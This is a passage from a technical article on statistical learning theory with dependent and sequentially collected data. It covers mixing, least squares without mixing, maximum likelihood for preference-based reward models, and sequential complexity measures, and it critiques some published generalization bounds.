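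If the reward model will serve only that rater, the effective sample size can be the full 10,000, because the comparisons can be independent given the rater's taste. The effective sample size therefore depends on what the developer wants to predict. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) notes that work on time series that don't mix addresses a different problem, predicting the next value given the previous ones.

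Failure to mix doesn't always make learning harder, even for the original target. A two-state chain that starts in a random state and switches at every step has second eigenvalue $-1$, so the formula above gives $\beta(k)=1/2$ for every $k$, and no amount of blocking yields a guarantee. Yet over any even number of steps, the chain spends exactly half its time in each state, which is more accurate than independent sampling can guarantee.

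## When dependence costs less than mixing suggests

The mixing time is the number of steps until observations are nearly independent. Dividing the sample size by it treats everything within that time as a single observation, which in some regression problems throws away most of the information. Suppose the engineer records the load on her mail server every minute, as a deviation from its long-run average, and models it as

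$$U_{t+1}=\theta U_t+\eta_t,$$

where the $\eta_t$ are independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and $|\theta|<1$. Her least-squares estimate has the error

$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{\sum_t\eta_tU_t}{\sum_tU_t^2}.$$

For large $n$, the least-squares estimate of $\theta$ in the autoregression $x_{t+1}=\theta x_t+\text{noise}$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\theta^2)/n}$. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.010 for $\theta=0$, when the observations are independent, and 0.0014 for $\theta=0.99$, when correlations take about 70 steps to halve. Keeping only every hundredth transition, so that those kept are nearly independent, would raise the standard error at $\theta=0.99$ to 0.014, ten times what it is with all the data.

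Each $\eta_t$ has mean zero given everything up to time $t$, so the terms $\eta_tU_t$ in the numerator are martingale differences, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, as with independent data. Dependence matters only in the denominator, where slow mixing helps because noise builds up in the load and makes $U_t^2$ larger. This improves the estimate of the coefficient but not the prediction of the next load. The excess squared error in that prediction is $(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$ times the variance of the load, and this product averages about $\sigma^2/n$ whatever $\theta$ is.

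Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, proved a version for a $d$-dimensional state with $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+\eta_t$. They assume Gaussian noise and that no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Let $G_k=\sum_{s<k}A^s(A^s)^\top$, which measures how much noise builds up in the state over $k$ steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error of least squares in the operator norm is at most a constant times

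$$\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(d/\delta)+\ln\det(G_nG_k^{-1})}{n\,\lambda_{\min}(G_k)}},$$

provided $n/k$ exceeds a constant times the numerator. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(G_k)$ is at least 1 and never falls as $k$ grows. Even $k=1$ therefore gives the rate for independent inputs, up to logarithms, and the required sample size then contains no mixing time.

The theorem covers eigenvalues equal to 1, for which the system never mixes. In one dimension with $\theta=1$, the error shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. From any starting state, new noise spreads the next $2k$ states enough in every direction for least squares to work, so the proof doesn't need mixing. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (Yüksel, Even and Flammarion, 2025) extended this kind of result to systems whose next state depends linearly on several previous states, again matching the independent rate up to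 logarithmic factors.

### Noise and coverage

The same split works for regression with other hypothesis classes. Let $Y_t=f^*(X_t)+W_t$, where $f^*$ belongs to the class and $W_t$ has mean zero given $X_t$ and everything before it. The inputs may depend on each other and on earlier noise. Write $g=\hat f-f^*$ for the error of the least-squares fit. Because $\hat f$ fits the data at least as well as $f^*$, expanding the squares gives $\sum_tg(X_t)^2\le2\sum_tW_tg(X_t)$. Doubling both sides and subtracting $\sum_tg(X_t)^2$ gives

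$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^ng(X_t)^2\le\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big[4W_tg(X_t)-g(X_t)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is the noise term. Noise can make a wrong candidate look good, but the subtracted square grows faster than the noise as the candidate gets worse.

For a list of $M$ candidates fixed in advance, the noise term has a bound that holds however slowly the inputs mix. Suppose the noise is sub-Gaussian given the past, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with variance $\sigma^2$. Conditioning on the past one observation at a time shows that the exponential of one candidate's sum, divided by $8\sigma^2$ before exponentiating, has expectation at most 1. By Markov's inequality and a union bound, the noise term is then at most $8\sigma^2\ln(M/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidates, 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.05$, this is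 $0.013\sigma^2$.

This bounds the error only at the inputs in the sample. If the sample contains few inputs of some kind, the fit may be much worse on new inputs of that kind. The proof therefore also needs coverage, meaning that every candidate far from $f^*$ has an average squared error over the sample that is at least a fixed fraction of its expected squared error. The condition is one-sided because overestimating a candidate's error does no harm.

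Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, put the two parts together. Let $\mathcal M_n$ be the largest value of the noise term over the class, and let $\|\hat f-f^*\|^2$ be the expected squared error on a fresh copy of the input sequence. If every candidate is within $B$ of $f^*$, then for any radius $r$ up to $B$,

$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\le8\,\mathbb E[\mathcal M_n]+r^2+B^2N_r\exp\Big(-\frac{n\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8C\|\Gamma\|^2}\Big).$$

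Here $N_r$ is the size of a cover of the candidates at distance $r$ from $f^*$. $\|\Gamma\|$ measures dependence among the inputs. It equals 1 when the inputs are independent, and it stays below a constant that depends on the mixing time when their $\phi$ coefficients fall exponentially. The constants $C$ and $\alpha$ come from a condition on the class that Ziemann and Tu call hypercontractivity. For each error $g$ in the cover, the expected fourth power averaged over the sequence must be at most $C$ times the $\alpha$-th power of the expected square, averaged the same way. An error concentrated on rare inputs has a large expected fourth power relative to its expected square, so it requires a large $C$.

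Mixing appears only in the exponential term. If $\alpha=2$, the radius drops out of the exponent. Once $n$ is large compared with $C\|\Gamma\|^2\ln N_r$, the term is then negligible and the bound has the same order as for independent data. Boundedness alone gives only $\alpha=1$. In that case the exponential is small only if $r^2$ is of order $\|\Gamma\|^2\ln N_r/n$, so dependence again reduces the effective sample size in the leading term.

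### The initial phase

These rates apply only once the sample is long enough for coverage. The mail server from the earlier example spends 1% of its time in spam campaigns, and its dependence shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step. If a candidate differs from $f^*$ only during campaigns, its error has $\alpha=2$ and $C=100$, and $\|\Gamma\|^2$ is about 730. The lemma behind the theorem then bounds the chance that the sample understates this candidate's squared error by half or more by $e^{-n/584{,}000}$. The bound falls to 5% at about 1.75 million messages.

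A normal approximation to the share of campaign messages suggests that about 20,000 messages would be enough, compared with roughly 1,100 if the messages were independent. The theorem has the right rate, but its initial phase is almost 90 times too long for this chain. An engineer with 10,000 messages couldn't use the theorem, though she would still have good reason to worry about coverage.

Richer classes need an even longer initial phase. Suppose the logarithm of the covering number at scale $\varepsilon$ grows like $\varepsilon^{-q}$, with $q$ between 0 and 2. With $\alpha=2$, the error shrinks like $n^{-2/(2+q)}$, as with independent data, after an initial phase slightly longer than order $(C\|\Gamma\|^2)^{1+q/2}$. Accepting an initial phase allows the inputs to mix quite slowly. With $\alpha=2$ and a fixed number of parameters, $\|\Gamma\|^2$ may even grow with $n$, provided it grows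 more slowly than $n$.

Some initial phase is unavoidable without more structure. Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, studied linear regression whose inputs come from a Markov chain with mixing time at most $\tau$. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number, which is large when the inputs rarely point in some direction. Even with no noise at all, they showed that for some chain the expected excess loss of any method is at least

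$$\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa^2}\Big(1-\frac{c}{\tau\kappa}\Big)^n$$

for a constant $c$, so the error stays substantial until $n$ is of order $\kappa\tau$. A chain that hasn't yet visited a rare state provides no information about the response there. The linear systems above avoid this because their own noise keeps pushing the state in every direction.

### When errors persist

All these upper bounds assume noise that is unpredictable from the past. This assumption fails when the hypothesis class is too simple. Suppose the engineer wants to predict whether each message belongs to a campaign, but her only candidates are constants. The best constant is 0.01, and its error is 0.99 throughout a campaign and −0.01 otherwise, so successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of her estimate is $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9)=19$ times what it would be with independent messages, so 10,000 messages give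 her about the same precision as 530 independent ones. If she could observe the server's state and let her candidates depend on it, the best candidate would have no error.

Bresler and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of loss in general. If the error of the best linear predictor may depend on the input, then for some chain every method has an expected excess loss of at least a constant times $\tau\sigma^2d/n$ once $n$ is large enough, where $d$ is the number of coefficients and $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error of the best linear predictor. To prove this, they construct two chains that have different best predictors but, with high probability, produce the same data over $n$ steps. The crude method of keeping roughly one observation in every $\tau$ achieves this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. If the noise is independent of the inputs and over time, the lower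 bound is only $\sigma^2d/n$, and another of their methods achieves it up to logarithmic factors after the initial phase.

The two sets of results differ in one assumption, a strong form of realisability, which requires the class to contain the conditional expectation of the response given the current input and the past. Containing the best function of the current input alone is not enough, because the errors of that function can still be correlated over time.

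Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, removed the mixing time from the leading term without this assumption. They require stationary $\beta$-mixing data and a class that is either convex or contains the best function of the current input. They also require the high moments of each error $f-f^*$ to be bounded by a power of its root mean square, where $f^*$ is now the best predictor in the class. Finite classes, smoothly parametrised classes and bounded classes of smooth functions all qualify. For $d$ parameters, the leading term is

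$$V\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},\qquad V=\sup_g\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{W_t\,g(X_t)}{\|g\|}\Big),$$

where $W_t$ is the error of $f^*$ and the supremum is over candidate errors near zero. The bound doesn't contradict the lower bound, because $V$ includes any correlation between the products $W_tg(X_t)$. For the engineer's constants, $V$ is 19 times its value for independent data. If the products are uncorrelated, $V$ is the same as for independent data, even when the inputs mix slowly.

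The proof still cuts the data into blocks, but it uses Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the variance of a block, while Hoeffding's depends only on its range. Suppose a rule fixed in advance errs on half of all messages, and the data are 10,000 messages in independent blocks of 12. If errors are uncorrelated within blocks, Bernstein's inequality bounds the gap by 0.022 with 95% confidence, and Hoeffding's by 0.042. With a million messages, the bounds are 0.0018 and 0.0042. The block length affects Bernstein's bound here only through a term of order $1/n$. Extending this to a whole class is harder, because a simple union bound puts the block length back in the leading term. The moment condition prevents that, so mixing affects only terms that shrink faster with $n$, and these determine how long the initial phase lasts.

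The training algorithm can also waste data that exact least squares would use. Bresler and colleagues examined stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each observation, with a constant step size and averaging of the later iterates. For some chains with independent noise, its error includes a factor of $\tau$ that the best methods avoid. When the error of the best linear predictor depends on the input, this algorithm can converge to the wrong coefficients. Experience replay, in which the algorithm stores past observations and draws from them at random, reduces the factor to $\sqrt\tau$ for one autoregressive process.

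### Maximum likelihood from many sequences

The square-loss theorems don't directly cover reward models fitted by maximum likelihood. In *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the full-sample rate to maximum likelihood when the data consist of $m$ independent sequences of length $T$. Dependence within a sequence can be strong, and the sequences need not mix.

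Their argument first treats each sequence as one example. The classical bound then limits the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted and true distributions of a whole sequence to order $d/m$, up to logarithms, for a model with $d$ parameters. Near the true parameter $\theta^*$, that distance is approximately

$$\tfrac14(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top I_T(\theta^*)(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $I_T$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply one sequence distinguishes nearby parameters. If the information grows in proportion to $T$, dividing by it gives a squared parameter error of order $d/(mT)$. Every observation then counts. The number of sequences still has to be large enough to bring the estimate close to $\theta^*$, where the quadratic approximation holds.

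The proof also requires the true distribution to be in the class. The information doesn't always grow with $T$. For example, if each sequence holds one rater's choices and the unknown parameter is the share of raters with a particular taste, the squared error stays of order $1/m$ however long the sequences are.

Shekhtman and colleagues note that earlier results showing no reduction in effective sample size for a single sequence cover either limited kinds of model or only the square loss. The mixing bounds remain the standard guarantee for a general loss function and one long sequence.

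### Two stronger claims

Two papers from 2023 make stronger claims, but each has a problem that shows up with the copied mail sample, where 1,000 distinct messages each appear ten times in a row.

Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, gives a bound for stationary $\phi$-mixing data in which the mixing time enters additively. Suppose the loss $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between examples, and let $D$ be the largest distance between any two examples. The stated bound is

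$$\mathbb E[f(X)]\le\max_{i\le n-\tau}f(X_i)+\frac{2L}{n-\tau}\sum_{k=\tau+1}^n\min_{i\le k-\tau}d(X_k,X_i)+\phi(\tau)+\frac{D\,e\ln(1/\delta)}{n-\tau}.$$

This form assumes $L=1$ or a rescaled distance in the last term. The bound works because the loss on a new example can't be much higher than the loss on a nearby training example. The second term estimates from the data how far new examples will lie from earlier ones. The bound holds for every such $f$ at once, so it doesn't involve the number of parameters.

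This bound is useful only in special cases. Its first term is the maximum training loss, so one badly misclassified message can make the bound useless. Maurer has a version that excludes a small share of outliers. The distances also shrink slowly unless the data are essentially low-dimensional. Dependence still affects the distance term indirectly, because a slowly moving sequence leaves more of the space unvisited.

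The last term is too small for dependent data. Suppose 0.2% of distinct messages are of a rare type at distance 1 from the rest, and a filter fails on exactly those. With $\tau=10$, messages ten steps apart are independent and $\phi(\tau)=0$. A sample of 1,000 distinct messages contains no rare one with probability 0.135. In that case, the first two terms are zero and the bound with $\delta=0.05$ is 0.0008, below the true loss of 0.002. The bound therefore fails at least 13% of the time, more than the intended maximum of 5%.

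The error is that Maurer applies a martingale inequality that conditions each observation on everything up to the previous step, but treats the result as if it conditioned only on observations at least $\tau$ steps back. Applying the inequality separately to each subsequence of observations spaced $\tau$ steps apart fixes the argument. This fix multiplies the last term by $\tau$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the mixing time no longer enters only additively.

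Lauer (2023), in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, claims that the standard bounds based on Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and Rademacher complexity hold unchanged for any dependent sequence. The risk in these bounds is

$$L_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(f(X_i),Y_i)\big],$$

where each expectation averages over all the sequences that could have occurred. For stationary data this is the expected loss on a fresh, independent example. It is what a user wants if she will apply the model to a new sequence, such as a machine after a reset. Under drift, it is only an average over past distributions.

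If a filter stays on the same mail stream, the relevant measure is its expected loss on the next message given the messages so far. A filter that fails only on campaign messages has an expected loss of 1% by Lauer's measure, but during a campaign it will fail on the next message with probability 0.9. Zimin and Lampert (2015) developed an estimator for this conditional risk in *Conditional Risk Minimization*, reasoning that the training data contain information about what comes next.

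Lauer's bound fails even for the risk it is meant to control. If the sample is one message copied 10,000 times and the class contains a single classifier that errs on half of all messages, the risk is 0.5, but the training error is zero with probability one half. Under Lauer's theorem, the risk would be within 0.054 of the training error with 95% confidence.

The proof uses the classical comparison with an imaginary sample, here made of independent draws. It flips the signs of the differences in loss between the two samples independently, which requires the differences to be jointly symmetric, but each is only symmetric about zero on its own. When the training messages are all copies of one message and the classifier gets them right, every difference is zero or positive. Independent sign flips would then make terms cancel that don't cancel in the actual sum. The copied sample also contradicts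 the separate concentration inequality for dependent data that the Rademacher bounds rely on.

Weaker uniform results still hold. *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*, an annotated bibliography, lists a proof that Vapnik–Chervonenkis classes satisfy uniform laws of averages under strong dependence. Such a law implies that the gap eventually vanishes, but doesn't bound it for 10,000 messages. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) gives a rate for some Markov chains that needn't be irreducible or aperiodic. It assumes the process is contractive, meaning that two copies driven by the same noise move closer together at each step. The autoregressive load satisfies this when $|\theta|<1$.

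For a single classifier fixed in advance, the training error is close to the average conditional risk along the observed sequence under any dependence, because each loss minus its conditional risk given the past is a martingale difference. In the copied sample, the loss equals the conditional risk on every message after the first.

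## Data gathered in sequence

Preference data are often dependent because earlier answers influence which comparisons are collected next. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons, fits a reward model, trains the language model to score well on it, and then asks raters to compare pairs of the new model's responses. The pairs in the second batch depend on the labels in the first. This sequence isn't stationary and needn't mix, so the blocking bounds don't apply. But given a prompt and two responses, the probabilities of a rater's choice may still be the same in every round. If they are, maximum likelihood on a finite class has the same guarantee as for independent data, with the same constant.

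### Maximum likelihood with chosen inputs

Let $x_i$ be the $i$th input, here a prompt with two responses, and $y_i$ its label. The distribution $Q_i$ from which $x_i$ comes may depend in any way on the earlier inputs and labels. The label then follows $p^*(\cdot\mid x_i)$, which depends on nothing but the input. The class is a list of $M$ conditional distributions, fixed in advance, that contains $p^*$. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *FLAMBE*, a paper on reinforcement learning, proved in an appendix that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the maximum-likelihood choice $\hat p$ satisfies

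$$\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{x\sim Q_i}\big\|\hat p(\cdot\mid x)-p^*(\cdot\mid x)\big\|_1^2\le8\ln(M/\delta).$$

The bound uses the total variation distance, which is half the $L^1$ distance, so its constant is 2. With two possible outcomes, the total variation distance is the error in the preference probability. Dividing by $n$ therefore bounds the mean squared error by $2\ln(M/\delta)/n$, the same as for independent comparisons. For a million reward functions and 10,000 comparisons, this is again 0.0034.

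The proof for independent data multiplied square roots of likelihood ratios and used the fact that the expectation of the product factors. When the developer chooses the inputs, the expectation doesn't factor, because $y_1$ influences $x_2$. Agarwal and colleagues handle this with a tangent sequence, which contains a second, imaginary example $(x_i',y_i')$ for each $i$. This example is drawn from the same $Q_i$, given the same real past, and gets its label from the same $p^*$. Only the real examples affect what the developer asks next, so the imaginary examples are independent of one another given the real data.

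Let $s_i(p)=\sqrt{p(y_i\mid x_i)/p^*(y_i\mid x_i)}$ for a candidate $p$. On the imaginary example, the same quantity has expectation $a_i(p)=1-D_i^2(p)/2$ given the real past, where $D_i^2(p)$ is the average squared Hellinger distance between $p$ and $p^*$ for inputs from $Q_i$. Dividing each real factor by this expectation gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{s_i(p)}{a_i(p)}\Big]=1.$$

We can check this by conditioning on everything before the last comparison. That past determines $a_n(p)$, which is also the conditional expectation of $s_n(p)$, so the last ratio has conditional expectation 1. That leaves the product of the first $n-1$ ratios, and repeating the argument removes them one at a time.

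The rest of the proof is the same as for independent data. Markov's inequality, a union bound and the fact that $\hat p$ fits at least as well as $p^*$ give $\sum_iD_i^2(\hat p)\le2\ln(M/\delta)$, and the squared Hellinger distance is at least the squared total variation distance. (Agarwal and colleagues use an inequality for the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the union bound, and it produces the same $\ln M$.)

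This argument does not need a mixing assumption, because each factor is conditional on the actual past and the error is an average over the $Q_i$ that the past produced. A proof needs mixing when it treats the next observation as if it came from one fixed distribution regardless of the past. Bounds that count the tokens of a text as observations rely on the same kind of conditioning on the past.

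The theorem restricts the labels more than the inputs. If a fault copies each comparison ten times, label included, the past determines the label of every copy after the first, so the theorem doesn't apply. It does apply if ten raters judge the same pair and their choices are independent given the pair. It doesn't apply to the single rater of unknown taste from the discussion of mixing, because her earlier choices help to predict her next one even when the pair is known.

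### Errors on the inputs actually visited

The theorem bounds the error under the distributions $Q_i$, which the data collection determined. Suppose the developer's procedure selects medical prompts in only 50 of 10,000 rounds and programming prompts in the rest. The total squared error is at most $2\ln(M/\delta)$, or 33.6 for a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$. The average squared error is therefore at most 0.0034 over the 9,950 programming comparisons, but the same total gives a bound of 0.67 over the 50 medical ones, which is almost uninformative because the squared difference between two probabilities is never more than 1.

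A guarantee for a distribution fixed in advance requires a coverage constant $C$. If no input is more than $C$ times as likely under that distribution as under the average of the $Q_i$, the mean squared error there is at most $C$ times $2\ln(M/\delta)/n$. Agarwal and colleagues choose their data to control this constant. They want a model of an environment that is accurate under any later strategy, so their algorithm looks for ways to reach every hidden state. Once no strategy can reach any state more than $\kappa$ times as often as it appears in the training data, and the training data include all $K$ actions equally often, the error under any strategy is at most $\kappa K$ times the training error.

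Low error on past inputs doesn't even imply low error on the next one. *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation* (2024) separates the two tasks, with maximum likelihood as the standard method for the first. As an extreme case, suppose raters always prefer the first response, and the list contains this rule and 999,999 others, each wrong about a different pair. Many rules can fit the past data perfectly, and maximum likelihood may pick one that is wrong about the next pair. This can happen 999,999 times, even though the chosen rule always fits every pair already seen. The halving algorithm instead predicts with a majority vote of all the rules still consistent with the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes on any list of a million rules that contains the true one.

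When labels are noisy, a weighted average can replace the vote. In each round, the forecaster predicts with the mean of the $M$ candidates' probabilities, weighting each candidate by its likelihood on the labels so far. The probability that these predictions assign to the whole sequence of labels is the plain average of the candidates' likelihoods, which is at least $1/M$ times the likelihood of $p^*$. Their total log-loss therefore exceeds that of $p^*$ by at most $\ln M$. A lemma in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) converts such a bound on log-loss into one on Hellinger distance. For this forecaster, the squared errors on the next input, summed over all rounds, are at most $\ln M$ in expectation, or 13.8 for a million candidates. The single best-fitting candidate has no such guarantee for the next pair.

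### Checking the likelihood as data arrive

The theorem above is for a sample size fixed in advance, but a developer who collects data in rounds will probably look at the results after each one and stop when they seem good enough. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, treat this problem with the likelihood ratio itself,

$$R_t(p)=\prod_{i=1}^t\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i)}{p^*(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

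For any fixed candidate, this product is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything so far, is its current value. This holds because the next factor has expectation $\sum_yp^*(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p^*(y\mid x)}=\sum_yp(y\mid x)=1$, however the developer chose $x$. By Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's to all times at once, a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$. The same bound holds for a supermartingale, whose expected next value is at most its current one.

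The likelihood ratio at the maximum-likelihood estimate is not a supermartingale. Suppose raters are indifferent between two responses, so the true probability is 0.5, and the class also contains candidates that assign 0.9 and 0.1 to the first response. Before any label, every ratio is 1. After one label, the ratio for the 0.9 candidate is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, which averages to 1. The ratio for the 0.1 candidate takes the same two values with the labels swapped, so it also averages to 1. But the maximum-likelihood estimate is whichever candidate assigned 0.9 to the observed label, so its ratio is always 1.8. In general, the expectation of a maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations, so this ratio tends to rise, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

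A union bound fixes this for a finite list. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no candidate's ratio ever reaches $M/\delta$, including the best-fitting candidate's. The developer can therefore keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within $\ln(M/\delta)$ of the maximum. This margin is 16.8 in the running example. With the same probability, the true distribution stays in this set at all times, so she can check the set after each comparison and stop whenever she likes.

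Alternatively, she can predict each label with an estimate made before seeing it. The numerator then becomes $\prod_i\hat p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$, and the ratio is again a martingale for any method of estimation. The loss of the predictions replaces $\ln M$, and it can be large. If the first label favours response A and an unrestricted maximum-likelihood estimate then gives A probability 1, a single label favouring B makes the loss infinite, and the confidence set contains every candidate.

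Mixing likelihoods (which has nothing to do with mixing processes) avoids this. The developer averages the candidates' ratios with weights that she fixed in advance, and an average of martingales is a martingale. With equal weights on $M$ candidates, the average likelihood is at least $1/M$ times the largest, so the resulting set is never bigger than the one from the union bound and can be much smaller. If 1,000 of the million candidates fit as well as the best one, the extra term in the bound falls from $\ln10^6=13.8$ to at most $\ln1{,}000=6.9$. For a smooth class with $d$ parameters, this term grows roughly like $(d/2)\ln n$.

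In sequential mixing, the weights may change after every label, as long as each prediction uses only earlier data. If the developer updates them by Bayes' rule, the product of her predictions equals the average likelihood under the starting weights, so she gets the same set as before. With most large models, she can only approximate this update. Kirschner and colleagues show that a poor approximation makes the set bigger, but the set still contains the truth with the stated probability if the class contains the truth.

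### Infinite classes and sequential complexity

*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) handles infinite classes with inputs chosen in sequence by replacing $M$ with a bracketing number. In the paper's examples, the brackets have to be narrow at every possible input, whereas with independent data they need only be narrow on average over one distribution.

Suppose raters compare a response with a padded version of it and are indifferent between the two. The amount of padding $x$ runs from 0 to 1. The hypothesis class contains the true model, which always gives the padded version a 0.5 chance of winning. For every threshold $\theta$, it also contains a model that gives the padded version a 0.9 chance when $x<\theta$ and a 0.1 chance otherwise. If the developer picks 10,000 values of $x$ at random, no threshold matches much more than half the labels, so maximum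 likelihood correctly selects the true model.

Suppose she instead looks for the threshold by bisection, starting at $x=1/2$, adding padding after a win, removing some after a loss, and halving the step each time. Some threshold always agrees with all the labels. After $n$ comparisons, its likelihood is $1.8^n$ times the true model's, so maximum likelihood selects it or another threshold that agrees with every label. The selected threshold's error is 0.4 at every input she visited, so the total squared error is $0.16n$, which grows without limit. The labels still followed the same law and the class still contained the true model, but noise in earlier labels now influenced the later inputs. With a list of a million thresholds, the bisection ends after about 20 steps, and the total squared error is about 3.2, well within the theorem's bound of 33.6.

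Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari introduced a measure of complexity in 2010 that detects this. Sequential Rademacher complexity is

$$\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n=\sup_{\mathbf x}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,f\big(x_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\Big],$$

where the $\sigma_t$ are random signs, as before. The difference from the classical definition is that the $t$th input may depend on the earlier signs. The inputs therefore form a binary tree, $\mathbf x$, and the signs pick a path through it. The supremum is over all such trees.

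The tree comes from the proof. The classical proof swaps an example for an imaginary one, but when inputs depend on earlier results, a swap changes everything collected afterwards. The proof for sequential data therefore uses a tangent sequence and lets later inputs vary with earlier swaps. For losses between 0 and 1, it gives a uniform law for martingales, which states that the expected value of the largest gap over the class between average loss and average conditional expected loss given the past is at most $2\mathfrak R^{\text{seq}}_n$. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) develops this law for general dependent processes.

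For threshold functions that take the values 0 and 1, the classical complexity with 10,000 inputs is about 0.008. The sequential complexity is 0.5, the largest possible value, for every $n$, because for each path through the bisection tree some threshold matches the signs. Thresholds are therefore easy to learn from independent data but impossible to learn from adversarial sequences. An opponent who follows the bisection tree and labels each input by a coin toss makes any learner wrong half the time on average, while the best threshold in hindsight is never wrong. According to *Majorizing Measures, Sequential Complexities, and Online Learning* (2021), the smallest average regret that any learner can guarantee for absolute loss equals the sequential complexity up to a factor of 2.

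The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest tree on which the class can match every pattern of labels. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) traces it to Littlestone's work on learning without noise. It is never smaller than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, and *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that the difference can be arbitrarily large. Thresholds, for example, have infinite Littlestone dimension but Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension 1. *High-Arity Rademacher Complexity and Uniform Laws of Large Numbers* (2026) restates a bound for real-valued functions. If a version of the Littlestone dimension for such functions is at most $d$ at scale $\gamma$, there is a sequential cover with at most $(2en/\gamma)^d$ members. With $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.01$, the natural logarithm of this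 bound is about 155.

Many reward models avoid the problem, including those that are linear in fixed features, $r=\langle w,\varphi\rangle$, with $\|w\|\le B$ and $\|\varphi\|\le1$. The supremum over $w$ is $B\,\|\sum_t\sigma_t\varphi(x_t)\|/n$. Each $\sigma_t$ has mean zero given the earlier signs, which determine $x_t$, so the cross terms in the expected squared norm vanish. The sequential complexity is then at most $B/\sqrt n$, the same bound as for independent data. With a threshold, tiny changes in padding can reverse a prediction because the prediction jumps there.

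The supremum over trees can also be too pessimistic, since few developers collect data as an opponent would. *Online Learning* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2011) defined a version of this complexity for inputs generated under known restrictions. This version equals the classical complexity for independent data and never exceeds the worst-case value.

### Collecting preferences in rounds

Suppose the developer runs ten rounds of 1,000 comparisons, each with pairs from the current language model, and fits a reward model to all 10,000. The martingale theorem applies if the probabilities of raters' choices, given the pair, stay the same across rounds. It bounds the total squared error at 33.6, but all of that error could be in the last round. For pairs like those in the last round, it therefore guarantees only a mean squared error of at most 0.034, or a typical error of 0.18. Fitting the last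 1,000 comparisons alone would give the same guarantee. Pooling usually helps in practice, because reward functions that are wrong about new responses tend to be wrong about some old ones too, but guaranteeing an improvement requires a condition that connects error on new responses to error on old ones.

The eluder dimension, one such condition, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which candidates that agree on all the earlier inputs can still disagree on the next. If it is small, the fitted model can't keep being wrong about new pairs for long. In the example with 999,999 almost correct rules, the dimension is about as large as the class, which is why the mistakes could continue.

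*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses a version of it for a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one a rater prefers. The regret in a round is the best option's reward minus the average reward of the pair. The paper's algorithm, GINOP, fits a reward function by maximum likelihood and keeps every function whose log-loss is close to the minimum. It then picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus. The bonus is the largest disagreement among the remaining functions about the difference in reward between the two options. An option paired with itself gets no bonus, so the bonus favors comparisons with uncertain outcomes.

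Rewards are harder to learn than preference probabilities because the logistic curve is almost flat at its ends. If rewards lie between $-S$ and $S$, a small error in a probability can correspond to an error in reward about $\kappa\approx e^{2S}$ times as large. For $S=5$, $\kappa$ is about 22,000. Earlier bounds for linear rewards had a main term of order $\kappa\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds. Ben Yahmed and colleagues replace $\kappa$ in that term with the slope of the curve near the best option, where rewards differ little and the curve is steep. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward.

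That conclusion concerns the bound's main term for large $T$. The bound also has a second term, $\kappa$ times a factor that depends on the problem. If that factor is around 1, the second term is about 22,000, while $\sqrt T$ is only 100 after 10,000 rounds. The constants in the confidence set are also large. With a million reward functions, $S=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 comparisons, GINOP keeps every function whose total log-loss is within about 12,700 of the minimum. A function that gives all responses the same reward has a total log-loss of 6,931, so GINOP couldn't rule out even that one. For a finite list, the union bound above requires a margin of only 16.8.

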